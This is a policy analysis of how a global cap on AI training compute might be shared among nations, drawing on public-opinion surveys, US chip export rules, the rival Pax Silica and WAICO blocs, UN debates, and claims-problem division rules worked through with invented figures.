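Surveys reach far more people than laboratory experiments do, but respondents' answers have no consequences for them. In a conjoint experiment, a researcher shows people pairs of imaginary proposals whose features vary independently and at random. This lets the researcher estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support for a proposal.

Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) used this method to study support for climate treaties among about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Support rose when a treaty cost households less, divided the costs by a familiar fairness principle, included more countries and imposed a small sanction on those that missed their targets. In the United States, better treaty design raised support from 29 to 47 per cent. Cost still mattered a good deal, so fairness is one consideration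 among several. *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods* (Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve, 2017) likewise found that people's personal norms and the costs to their industry helped explain their support for climate policy.

*Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries, not only rich ones. Strong majorities supported a global carbon price whose proceeds would go to everyone in equal cash payments, which would work much like Singer's tradable equal shares. In a further survey of 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain, three-quarters of the Europeans and half of the Americans supported the policy, knowing it would cost them money. Respondents also backed a global carbon budget divided among countries in tradable shares, according to Global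 Government Forum's *Majority of citizens support development of global climate policy, study finds* (2025).

Fabre and colleagues ran several experiments to test whether people meant what they said and concluded that they did, which makes it harder to dismiss the answers as politeness. Yet the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, so sincere support from half the public does not bind a government. Fabre (2025) offers a partial explanation in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*. Support rose among people who came to see a global policy as likely after receiving new information. If few politicians propose such a policy because they think it hopeless, voters will keep thinking so too.

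### What publics want from limits on AI

Few surveys ask about compute. One exception is *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which asked people how much they agreed with a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. But it averaged the answers with those on two other bans and did not ask how countries should share the remaining compute.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents compared proposals for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. They chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, though the gap was modest in India and not statistically significant in China. They also preferred international to national rules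 in every country except China and the United States, which hold most of the compute. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

So people in the excluded countries in this sample are the most supportive of international rules, and people in the frontier states are the least. That is encouraging for a cap, but it doesn't show how people would view one run jointly by Washington and Beijing. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, offers more relevant evidence. In 2024 the researchers showed 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China proposals that varied in how many countries took part (from 40 to 160), who led the drafting, what the rules covered and how they would be enforced. Broad participation appealed most, and people in all six countries preferred the UN to lead.

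Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and India. A median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, against 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, found in parallel surveys that Americans and Chinese each trusted their own government most and the other's least. A council of those two powers would therefore start with little trust abroad, and each country's public would distrust the other's government.

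People can prefer one proposal and still accept another. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, even the less popular kinds of proposal scored above the midpoint of the scale. People in poorer countries also say they are willing to make sacrifices. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) reports that 55 per cent of people across 34 countries want their country to cooperate on global problems even at some cost to national interests. The figure was 81 per cent in India, 72 in Kenya and 71 in Nigeria. Yet India's government has refused for over half a century to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers unfair. Either Indians do not count that treaty as cooperation, or their leaders do not base such decisions on these polls.

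### Each country's favourite rule

Governments that think their share is too small usually call it unfair and cite a principle. Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the self-interested use of equity in international climate negotiations*, surveyed people around the world who worked on climate policy and asked which fairness rules each group of countries supported. A rule's economic cost to a region helped explain how strongly respondents thought the region supported it. Respondents were also more likely to say that a region appealed to fairness for good reasons if it was their own or backed the rule they personally preferred.

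This is evidence about how negotiators see one another, since Lange and colleagues could not directly observe what governments were thinking. The evidence also fits the halibut dispute, in which Canada and Europe each favoured the catch years that suited it.

The appeals may still be sincere. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the same papers from a real lawsuit over a road accident in Texas and asked them to settle it. When the students knew their side before reading, 28 per cent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it only afterwards. The first group seems to have sincerely read the papers in its own favour.

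Disagreement about what is fair complicates the lesson of the ultimatum game, where two strangers who have done nothing to earn the money can both see that an even split is fair. The United States could sincerely believe that compute should be divided by past use, and India that it should be divided equally per person. A split halfway between the two could then seem unfair to both countries, and both might refuse a deal that would leave them better off.

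Negotiators know which country they represent and who has chips now, but they know much less about who will need chips in 2045. They may therefore find it easier to agree on a rule for capacity that nobody has built yet.

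## Compute already rationed by country

In January 2025 the United States tried to divide compute among countries by sorting every country into one of three groups and limiting how many advanced chips most of them could buy. The motive was mainly rivalry with China, and the limits left American companies free to train whatever they liked at home, so the policy is an imperfect guide to a safety cap. It is still the closest any government has come to writing such a cap into law, and other governments' reactions to it are evidence of how they might receive one.

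### The diffusion rule's three tiers

The United States can restrict sales of most advanced chips, wherever they are made, because nearly all depend on American designs, software or machines. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used this power since October 2022 to limit sales to China. In the last days of the Biden administration, it extended the controls worldwide in what became known as the AI diffusion rule.

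The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips freely. The bottom tier was about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, and officials would normally refuse to license sales to them. The middle tier was the remaining 150 or so countries. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), officials would normally approve sales to each of these countries until it had used up a fixed allowance, and then refuse them.

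The rule measured the allowance in total processing performance, a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million points from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double that, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*.

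India and Iceland were both in the middle tier and had the same allowance, which came to one chip for every 29,000 Indians and one for every eight Icelanders. Dividing chips equally among states, as the ITU's plan does with satellite positions, makes little sense by population or need. The limit would also have affected few countries, because most of the 150 could not have powered or paid for 50,000 chips. Those likely to reach it, such as India, Malaysia and the Gulf states, had the money or the engineers to look for another supplier.

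Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the allowance. Neither did chips belonging to companies that BIS had approved, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A company from any country outside the bottom tier could apply to build data centres in a particular country, but only companies from the top tier could get approval to build almost anywhere. Companies with this broader approval had to keep at least 75 per cent of their chips in the top tier and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their chips in the United States.

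An American company with a million chips could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Poland, which had an allowance of only 50,000 for everyone else. A compute budget that counted chips by location would have credited them all to Poland.

Some of the reasons BIS gave concerned safety, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. But President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, spoke of protecting American technological leadership.

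Safety also seems to have been a secondary aim of the rule. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues use, 50,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks and 10^27, the highest threshold anyone has proposed for a ban, in under eight months. The rule would have slowed some countries' progress, but it would not have stopped any country, least of all the United States, from doing a very large training run.

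### Allies in the middle tier

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. The other 17, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states, were in the middle tier. So were 19 of NATO's 32 members, as well as Israel, Switzerland and Singapore.

The European Commission objected on the day BIS published the rule. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said that Europe was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Goods move freely within the EU's single market, but the rule would have treated Spain and Portugal differently.

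Many of these governments had accepted for decades that the United States was the stronger partner, but being ranked below their neighbours was new. In the ultimatum game, people refuse a low offer much more often when the proposer could easily have made an equal one, and here the United States had been willing to give 18 other countries unlimited access. Companies could also earn approval by meeting security standards, but countries had no comparable way to move up to the top tier.

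American companies also opposed the rule. Nvidia called it misguided, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that middle-tier countries would turn to China for their AI infrastructure. Both companies stood to sell more without the rule, but Smith's argument fits Barrett's model, in which a penalty for staying outside a treaty works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere.

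On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". The law firm Gibson Dunn had predicted, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. The prediction held, since controls on China continued, but the formula lasted only four months.

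The rule's short life shows that ranking countries caused serious political problems even for the government with the most power to enforce a ranking. It provides no evidence about whether countries would have cheated on their allowances. The size of the political problems is hard to judge, because a new president and a well-funded industry campaign also worked against the rule. A government that believed a cap was preventing a catastrophe might have tolerated more complaints from Poland.

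### Deals and licences in place of a formula

With the allowances gone, each government negotiated for chips separately. The same week, President Trump visited the Gulf, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that could let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. That annual maximum would be ten times what the diffusion rule had allowed over three years. The Emirates had money, electricity and Trump's attention, which most of the middle tier lacked. A country such as Ghana may have been better off under the old formula, even though it was insulting.

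Even China got somewhat easier terms for a time. On 15 January 2026, BIS began reviewing sales of certain chips there, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would deny them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Sellers had to certify that the United States had enough supply, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and check who would use them. Trump had announced that the government would take a quarter of the revenue. The supply condition gives American buyers first claim on scarce chips, much as India kept its vaccines at home in 2021.

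Controls on where chips go don't stop a company from renting chips in another country, as Chinese developers did through data centres abroad. In November, BIS (2026) published a rule to close this gap, effective 19 November. BIS described the chips as "super intelligence" technology and said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions.

Under the new rule, sellers need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Operators must add together sites that work as one, so they cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster. The rule also applies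 if a data centre takes on such customers later, and operators who already serve them have 90 days to get a licence.

This threshold is far stricter than the old country allowance, though 760 H100s could still reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the MIRI draft in about fifteen days. The American rule also goes by where a company is headquartered, so under a compute budget, a model that a Chinese company trained in Malaysia would count against China's share. This approach would suit a safety cap because it guards against pooling, but it requires each data centre to know its customers well and report on them to a foreign government.

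The same rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule and added new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS cited the risk that chips sent to these countries would end up in China. Companies with American headquarters or American parents are exempt if sellers report the transactions. A Brazilian company therefore needs a licence to equip a data centre in São Paulo, but an American cloud company does not.

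In some ways the new requirement is worse for the five countries than the diffusion rule the allies complained about. Under that rule, each government at least knew how many chips to expect. The new requirement sets no number and leaves each application to an official's judgement, so it does poorly on Franck's test of determinacy. It has drawn fewer complaints so far, perhaps because it is only a few weeks old, and perhaps because it affects five countries instead of 150.

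### Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation

Washington has also tried to attract partners. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on securing the supply of AI models, chips and critical minerals. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and the United States encourages them to coordinate their export controls, according to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pax Silica had 25 signatories by the autumn of 2026, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. In June, a looser group of 35 countries signed an "AI Opportunity Statement", which commits them to little more than a shared vision.

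China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine governments signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. President Xi Jinping promoted it together with China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

These groups have 53 members between them, so about 140 countries belong to neither. Neither group limits how much compute its members may use. They matter to a cap because they show what a rival bloc might look like and how hard the two leading powers are prepared to compete for members.

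In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes the letter's central line, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft does not name China, but it says that nobody can belong to both Pax Silica and initiatives whose expectations conflict with it. An American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". The Chinese embassy said that politicising trade and technology would hold back AI everywhere.

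Reuters could not establish when the letter would go out or whether officials would change it first. The letter was a rather risky bargaining move. A non-binding declaration is easy to join because it requires little, and an ultimatum makes joining much more burdensome without adding benefits. Governments with a good Chinese offer might leave.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration in June 2026 and the founding agreement of the Chinese-led WAICO about three weeks later. In late October it was still the only member of both, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by RUSI, a defence think tank in London.

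Kazakhstan needs American hardware. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and the first opened late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models use weights that Meta published. Firebird, an American company, has agreed to develop a site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city with plenty of electricity, where the government says 100,000 Nvidia chips will eventually run. That is at least twice the basic allowance the country would have had under the diffusion rule, so the owner would have needed separate approval.

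China supplies other parts of Kazakhstan's AI industry. At the Shanghai conference in July, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi, spoke second, and said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

The United States has a reason to be patient with Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals. China has used its near-monopoly over such minerals as leverage in the tariff war, and Washington could hardly punish Kazakhstan without losing some of what it wanted from Pax Silica. There is no sign of punishment so far, and on 2 October Kazakhstan's telecoms company signed a preliminary agreement with Firebird's local business to build a data centre.

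Kazakhstan's success with both powers depends on the rivalry between them. If Washington and Beijing ran a compute cap together, as in the MIRI draft, a country in its position could no longer play one against the other, and its minerals would give it less leverage. A joint cap would leave a rival bloc without its obvious leader, but it would also remove bargaining power that countries without much compute have only recently found. Those countries would want something in return, and might reasonably ask for a written commitment.

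China has far fewer advanced chips to export than the United States, and by August Beijing was considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its best models. A government that chose China as its alternative would therefore face some of the same risk of being cut off.

### Pacing at the United Nations

In September 2026, executives from OpenAI and Anthropic spoke alongside governments at a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that AI could escape human control and that no country could contain this danger alone. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that speakers mostly agreed about the danger but disagreed about the response.

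The United States rejected international controls, in line with President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down, while China called for shared global governance and public regulation of technology companies. China's representative, Fu Cong, warned against major powers using their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony", and said that AI should be an asset for all humanity and not a game for rich countries. This is the same argument the excluded countries make, although China has the second-largest stock of compute in the world.

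Summits between the two countries' presidents have done little to close the gap. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, they suspended parts of their trade war, including China's newest controls on rare-earth minerals, and the Chinese account listed AI among several possible areas of cooperation. Neither meeting produced limits on AI training or chips. The Lima agreement was worth having, but both sides already had good reason to do what they promised.

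Finland and Norway made a more detailed proposal on 21 September. They called for control of frontier models, with tests before release, independent evaluation, common standards and work towards a possible international institution. Twenty-two leaders supported the proposal at the start, according to Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*.

Among countries without frontier compute, Pakistan gave the most careful answer to such proposals. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries would set the pace while restrictions held the others back, turning a safety agenda into what he called a strategy of technological exclusion. He argued that because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled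 AI, a handful of companies or governments should not decide how to manage them. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) adds that he wanted these decisions made in UN forums open to every country, and that he praised WAICO, of which Pakistan is a founding member.

Dar accepted the reason for a cap but objected to one way of running it. That is encouraging, because a different design could answer his objection. The American rules of 2025 and 2026 help explain his worry, since they are the only limits on compute that governments have experienced, and outsiders had no vote on any of them.

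### Access, voice and freedom to build

Governments made three kinds of demands in September: access to AI and the technology behind it, a voice in making the rules, and freedom to build their own systems. Several governments made more than one. The table sorts the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix collected, together with Tokayev's in Shanghai, by demand.

| Government | What it asked for | Main demand |
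|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | technology transfer, training and affordable technology | access |
| South Korea | a global AI hub so that nobody misses the basic benefits | access |
| DR Congo | a fund to build capacity, and recognition of its cobalt | access |
| Barbados | rules that every state has had a chance to shape | voice |
| South Africa | an African stake in the rules, and more processing of minerals in Africa | voice |
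| Türkiye | a UN convention on AI | voice |
| India | each nation's right to develop its own models | freedom to build |
| Nigeria | no surrender of its technological future to "paranoia" | freedom to build |
| Argentina | no regulation in advance of harm | freedom to build |
| Kazakhstan | infrastructure and capacity of its own for every state | freedom to build |
| Pakistan | open UN forums, and no exclusion in the name of safety | voice and freedom to build |

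None of these governments asked for a numerical share of the world's compute, whether based on population, need or past use. That may be because no compute budget was being negotiated, and a speech to the General Assembly is poorly suited to proposing formulas. Still, the omission suggests that governments would care more about who decides and what a country may do than about the size of their share.

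Access is the easiest demand to satisfy under a cap, because frontier states can send Bangladesh cheaper services or engineers to teach there without training above the ceiling. They would have to spend money and give up some control over their technology. DR Congo is a harder case. It supplies much of the world's cobalt, but the diffusion rule put it in the bottom tier with China and Russia because of its arms embargo. Kazakhstan's minerals brought it offers from both powers, but a country with less diplomatic room may export its minerals without getting any chips in return.

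Frontier states would give up more by granting other countries a voice, because they could then be outvoted. The demand for a voice is well founded here. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued for it because AI will affect every state, and Dar because every state bears the risk. Even a generous allowance of chips would not answer either argument. A two-member council would not meet Mottley's demand at all unless other countries had helped write its founding treaty.

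Whether a cap leaves countries free to build their own models depends on how high it is. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended every nation's right to develop its own models in line with its goals. India could do this for years under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but it would quickly reach a cap of 10^24, and the leading countries would keep their head start. The lower the cap, the more India would need something else in return, perhaps the right to use or adapt the leading countries' existing models.

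Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, acknowledged that countries could use AI to wage war but emphasized health, education and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, described regulation as giving some people power to limit what everyone else can create. A government that doubts the danger gains nothing from a fairer division of a limit it considers unnecessary. Better evidence of the danger might persuade it, as might a cap too high to affect its own companies.

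## One compute budget divided under each principle

A compute budget would give each government a number, though none of those that spoke in September asked for one. In this example, four countries share a budget of 100 units a year. Frontier A starts with 70 units, rival B with 20, middle power C with 9 and poor D with 1. All the numbers are invented, including the later ones for how much each country values its safety. No real treaty provides a model, because none of the thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten collected is a total for countries to share.

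### Four ways to divide 100 units

| Country | People (millions) | Past use | Per head | Half past use, half per head | 5 units each, rest by past use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 70 | 10 | 40 | 61 |
| B | 1,400 | 20 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 21 |
| C | 100 | 9 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 12.2 |
| D | 1,200 | 1 | 40 | 20.5 | 5.8 |

D has 1,200 million of the 3,000 million people, so dividing the 100 units by population gives it 40. The blend gives it half of 1 plus half of 40, or 20.5 units. With the reserve, each country first gets 5 units, and D also gets 1 per cent of the remaining 80, for a total of 5.8.

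Equal shares per person would cut C's compute by almost two-thirds, because C has 9 per cent of the compute and only 3.3 per cent of the people. Yet C would count as an excluded country if it had no say over the cap. Rich countries with small populations are in much the same position, so a campaign for equal shares could not count on support from every excluded country.

C does best under the reserve. Each country gives up a fifth of its past-use share and gets 5 units back, so those with a past-use share below 25 units gain, and only A loses. If the four countries voted, the reserve would beat past use by three to one. On every other pair of formulas they would split two to two, with A and C backing the one that gives more weight to past use and B and D backing the one that gives more weight to population.

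The reserve looks generous because only four countries share it. If 190 countries shared the same 20 units equally, each would get about a tenth of a unit.

### Three rules for a cap of 60

Suppose better training methods make 100 units unsafe and the cap falls to 60, while the four countries still want the 70, 20, 9 and 1 units they had. Economists call this a claims problem. Several parties' claims on something add up to more than there is, so they need a rule for dividing it. The usual example is a bankrupt firm and its creditors.

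Barry O'Neill gave the problem its modern mathematical form in 1982, and Thomson's *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (2014) surveys the large literature that followed. A division rule must hand out the whole amount, take nothing from any claimant, and give no claimant more than it claimed. *The global carbon budget* (Gimenez-Gomez, Teixido-Figueras and Vilella, 2016) applies the idea to emissions, because countries' claims add up to more carbon than the budget allows.

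Three rules matter most here.

The proportional rule cuts every claim by the same fraction. If nations claim 100 units in total and only 60 are available, each gets 60 per cent of its claim. Thomson traces the rule to Aristotle, and *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023) calls it the rule most used in practice.

Constrained equal awards gives every nation the same amount, except that none gets more than its claim. With 60 units to divide, D, C and B receive their full claims of 1, 9 and 20 units, and A gets the remaining 30.

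Constrained equal losses makes every country lose the same amount, except that no country can lose more than its claim. The four countries must lose 40 units in total. C and D claim only 10 units together, less than the 20 they would lose if all four lost equally, so they lose their whole claims. A and B split the remaining 30 units of loss and lose 15 each.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
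| Claim | 70 | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| Proportional | 42 | 12 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Constrained equal awards | 30 | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| Constrained equal losses | 55 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rules both treat countries equally in some sense, but they are opposite extremes. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) reports that no rule divides an amount more evenly than equal awards or less evenly than equal losses. A diplomat from A could argue for equal losses as "an equal sacrifice from every nation" and leave C and D with nothing.

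Fisheries economists have argued for the equal-awards rule, and their reasoning partly applies to compute. Inarra and Skonhoft point out in *Restoring a Fish Stock* that quotas proportional to past catches give the most to the fleets that did most to deplete the stock. Similarly, one could object that a proportional division of compute gives the most to A, whose long build-up is much of the reason a cap is needed.

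### The Talmud's answer

An older rule falls between these. The Talmud, the ancient compilation of Jewish law, discusses a man who dies owing his three wives 100, 200 and 300. If he leaves 100, they share it equally. If he leaves 300, they get 50, 100 and 150, which is proportional. If he leaves 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, which looks like neither. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* (Schecter, 2012) reports that the game theorist Robert Aumann heard about the passage from his son, a Talmud student.

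In 1985 Aumann and Michael Maschler published a rule that produces all three answers. When the estate is less than half of the total claims, the rule divides it equally, except that no one gets more than half her claim. When the estate is larger, everyone gets at least half her claim, and the rule makes the losses as equal as that minimum allows.

With 60 units, the Talmud rule gives A 45, B 10, C 4.5 and D 0.5. C and D still get something, but less than a proportional cut would give them.

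### What counts as a claim

Even the rule most favorable to small claimants gives A half the budget. B, C and D claim only 30 units between them and no country may get more than its claim, so at least 30 units must go to A under any rule of this kind. D's population of 1,200 million does not affect the division. Negotiators who agree to treat past use as the claim therefore settle where half the budget goes before they choose a rule.

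Suppose instead that D may claim 20 units because its hospitals, schools and firms could use them. The proportional rule now gives A 35.3 units, B and D 10.1 each, and C 4.5. Equal awards gives A, B and D 17 each, and C 9. D's larger claim reduces A's allocation by 6.7 units under the proportional rule and by 13 under equal awards.

If countries could claim whatever they liked, they would exaggerate, and some rules reward this more than others. If A doubled its claim to 140, it would get 49.4 units instead of 42 under the proportional rule and all 60 under equal losses, but still 30 under equal awards.

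Equal awards has a different weakness, which Thomson notes: a claimant can gain by splitting in two. If ten companies in A each claimed 7 units, they would get 49.2 units between them, B and C would get 4.9 each, and D would get its 1. The rule prevents this only if the treaty counts each country as one claimant, whoever owns the chips. Equal losses can instead reward claimants for merging. If B, C and D put in one joint claim for 30, they would get 10 units between them instead of 5. Neither splitting nor merging helps claimants under the proportional rule, which is perhaps part of the reason people use it so much.

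Past shortfalls could also count. *Historical claims problems* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) adds what each party failed to get in earlier years to its present claim, applies an ordinary rule to the enlarged claims, and ensures that no party gets more than its present claim. Suppose export controls had kept B from buying 20 units it wanted. Its claim rises to 40, and the proportional rule gives A 35 units, B 20, C 4.5 and D 0.5. B gets everything it now asks for, but part of its gain comes from the shares of C and D, which imposed no controls. A government that wanted the gain to come only from A's share would have to write that into the formula.

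Claims also change from year to year. *Allocating CO2 emissions* models how one period's allocation of emissions changes national incomes, and so the claims countries make in the next. Compute allocations would probably have a similar effect. If D gets nothing under equal losses this year, it will build no industry that could support a claim next year.

### Floors and repeated cuts

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose a compromise between the proportional and equal-awards rules. Each claimant first gets a fixed floor, or its whole claim if that is smaller. The rule then divides the rest in proportion to the unmet part of each claim. They compare this to English football's Premier League, which divides part of its television money equally among clubs and pays more for success. With 60 units and a floor of 5, A gets 39, B 12.9, C 7.1 and D 1.

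This floor is weaker than the reserve in the first table because D claims only 1 unit and can't get more than it claims. If the 5-unit reserve were kept when the budget is cut to 60, the shares would be 33, 13, 8.6 and 5.4, and D would get more than five times its claim.

A safety cap may have to fall several times as training methods improve, so it matters whether a rule gives the same allocation when one large cut is split into two smaller ones. All three standard rules do. If the cap falls from 100 to 40, equal awards gives A 15 units, B 15, C 9 and D 1, whether the cap falls all at once or first to 60 and then to 40. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that their floor also has this property.

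The Talmud rule fails this test. A single cut to 40 gives A 25 units, but if the cap stops at 60 first and the countries then treat their new shares as their claims, A gets 32.5 and every other country gets half of what the single cut would give it. A would push for small steps and the others for one large cut, and the dispute could delay a cut needed for safety. Counting past shortfalls causes a similar problem, since Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues show that a rule can lose this property when it takes history into account.

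### Which rule people prefer

Thomson also reviews the few experiments on how people think such shortages should be divided. In one by Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl, support for the proportional rule was strongest when the claims were fairly similar, and support for equal awards grew as the claims became more unequal. When pairs of people negotiated over real money, their agreements were closer to equal awards. In another experiment, by Carmen Herrero and colleagues, a large majority settled on the proportional rule, though its size depended on how the researchers described the problem.

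Kristof Bosmans and Erik Schokkaert found that people divided similar shortages differently depending on how they were described. People leaned towards the proportional division when the story was about investors in a bankrupt firm, and towards a more equal one when it was about pensioners who could not get their promised pensions.

Compute can be described either way. A would say that its companies invested in the chips, while D would say that everyone was promised a share in the benefits of AI. Claims of 70 and 1 are also extremely unequal, which would help D's case, based on Gächter and Riedl's evidence. But the participants in these experiments could not refuse a deal and keep 90 units of their own.

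### Who would stay

Return to the budget of 100 units and ask which countries would keep to it. On a simple version of Barrett's test, a country stays if

share + safety lost by leaving ≥ compute outside − penalty

with everything measured in units of compute. A safety value of 25 means that A would give up 25 units a year to keep the protection that its own departure would destroy. A has the highest value because the cap would hardly work without it. The penalty is whatever the other members can take away from a country that leaves, for instance by refusing to sell it chips. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes much the same requirement for fishing agreements.

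| Country | Safety lost by leaving | Compute outside | Smallest share that keeps it in, penalty 0 | Smallest share, penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 90 | 65 | 60 |
| B | 12 | 35 | 23 | 18 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, all four ways of dividing the 100 units lose at least one country. Dividing by past use loses B, which gets 20 units and needs 23 to stay. Equal shares per person and the half-and-half blend both lose A. The reserve loses both A, which gets 61 units and needs 65, and B, which gets 21 and needs 23.

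A penalty of 5 units is enough for past use and the reserve to keep all four countries in, although the reserve does so narrowly, since A gets 61 and needs 60. The other two formulas still lose A. Keeping A in would take a penalty of 25 units under the blend and 55 under equal shares per person.

Some division would have worked even without a penalty. A and B need 88 units between them, which leaves 12 for the other two or for making the deal more attractive. But no principle in the first table gives 65 to A and 23 to B, and it is hard to think of a justification for those shares other than that A and B can hold out for them. Each unit of penalty for departing from the agreement lowers what A and B each need by one unit, so a penalty of 5 raises the spare compute from 12 units to 22, which makes room for fairer shares.

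Like Posner and Weisbach's condition, the test allows a treaty that gives C and D nothing. It also leaves out pride. If D's government would rather stay outside than accept 1 unit for 1,200 million people, the right-hand side of the test needs another term to account for that.

### A rival supplier's offer to D

If a supplier outside the agreement offers D 12 units to leave and the penalty stays at 5, D leaves under past use, because staying is worth 1 + 5 = 6 and leaving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. Under the reserve, staying is worth 5.8 + 5 = 10.8, so D stays. The other three countries' sums are unchanged, and the reserve is the only one of the four formulas that keeps all four countries in the agreement.

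D needs 2 units to stay, so a much smaller reserve would be enough. With a reserve of r units for each country, D gets 1 + 0.96r and A gets 70 − 1.8r. D stays if r is at least about 1.05, and A stays if r is at most about 5.55. A reserve of 5 is near the top of that range. It would let the supplier raise its offer to 15.8 units before D would leave, but A gets 9 units less than it would with no reserve.

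A could use less compute to keep D from leaving by giving it one extra unit and giving B and C nothing extra, but C would notice. Under past use, C would leave only for an offer of more than 19 units. If threatening to leave brings extra compute, though, C and every other country in its position have a reason to look for offers. A reserve that goes to everyone takes more compute but doesn't reward threats.

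### If nobody can punish A

The weakest assumption is probably that A faces the same penalty as the other countries. The main penalty available is withholding chips, and A, with 70 per cent of the compute, may well design them. A revised example would therefore set A's penalty to zero and leave everything else unchanged, including the others' penalty of 5.

A now needs 65 units again. The formula with a reserve of 5 gives it only 61, so it leaves. Dividing by past use gives it 70, so it stays, but D still goes to the rival supplier. None of the four formulas now keeps every nation in, although only one number has changed.

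With a smaller reserve of 2 units each, A gets 66.4, B 20.4, C 10.3 and D 2.9, and all four stay in the agreement. But the workable range has narrowed, since A leaves if the reserve is above about 2.8 units and D leaves if it is below 1.05. Negotiators would have to choose a reserve in that range without knowing its limits, and each government would have an incentive to exaggerate what it could get outside the agreement.

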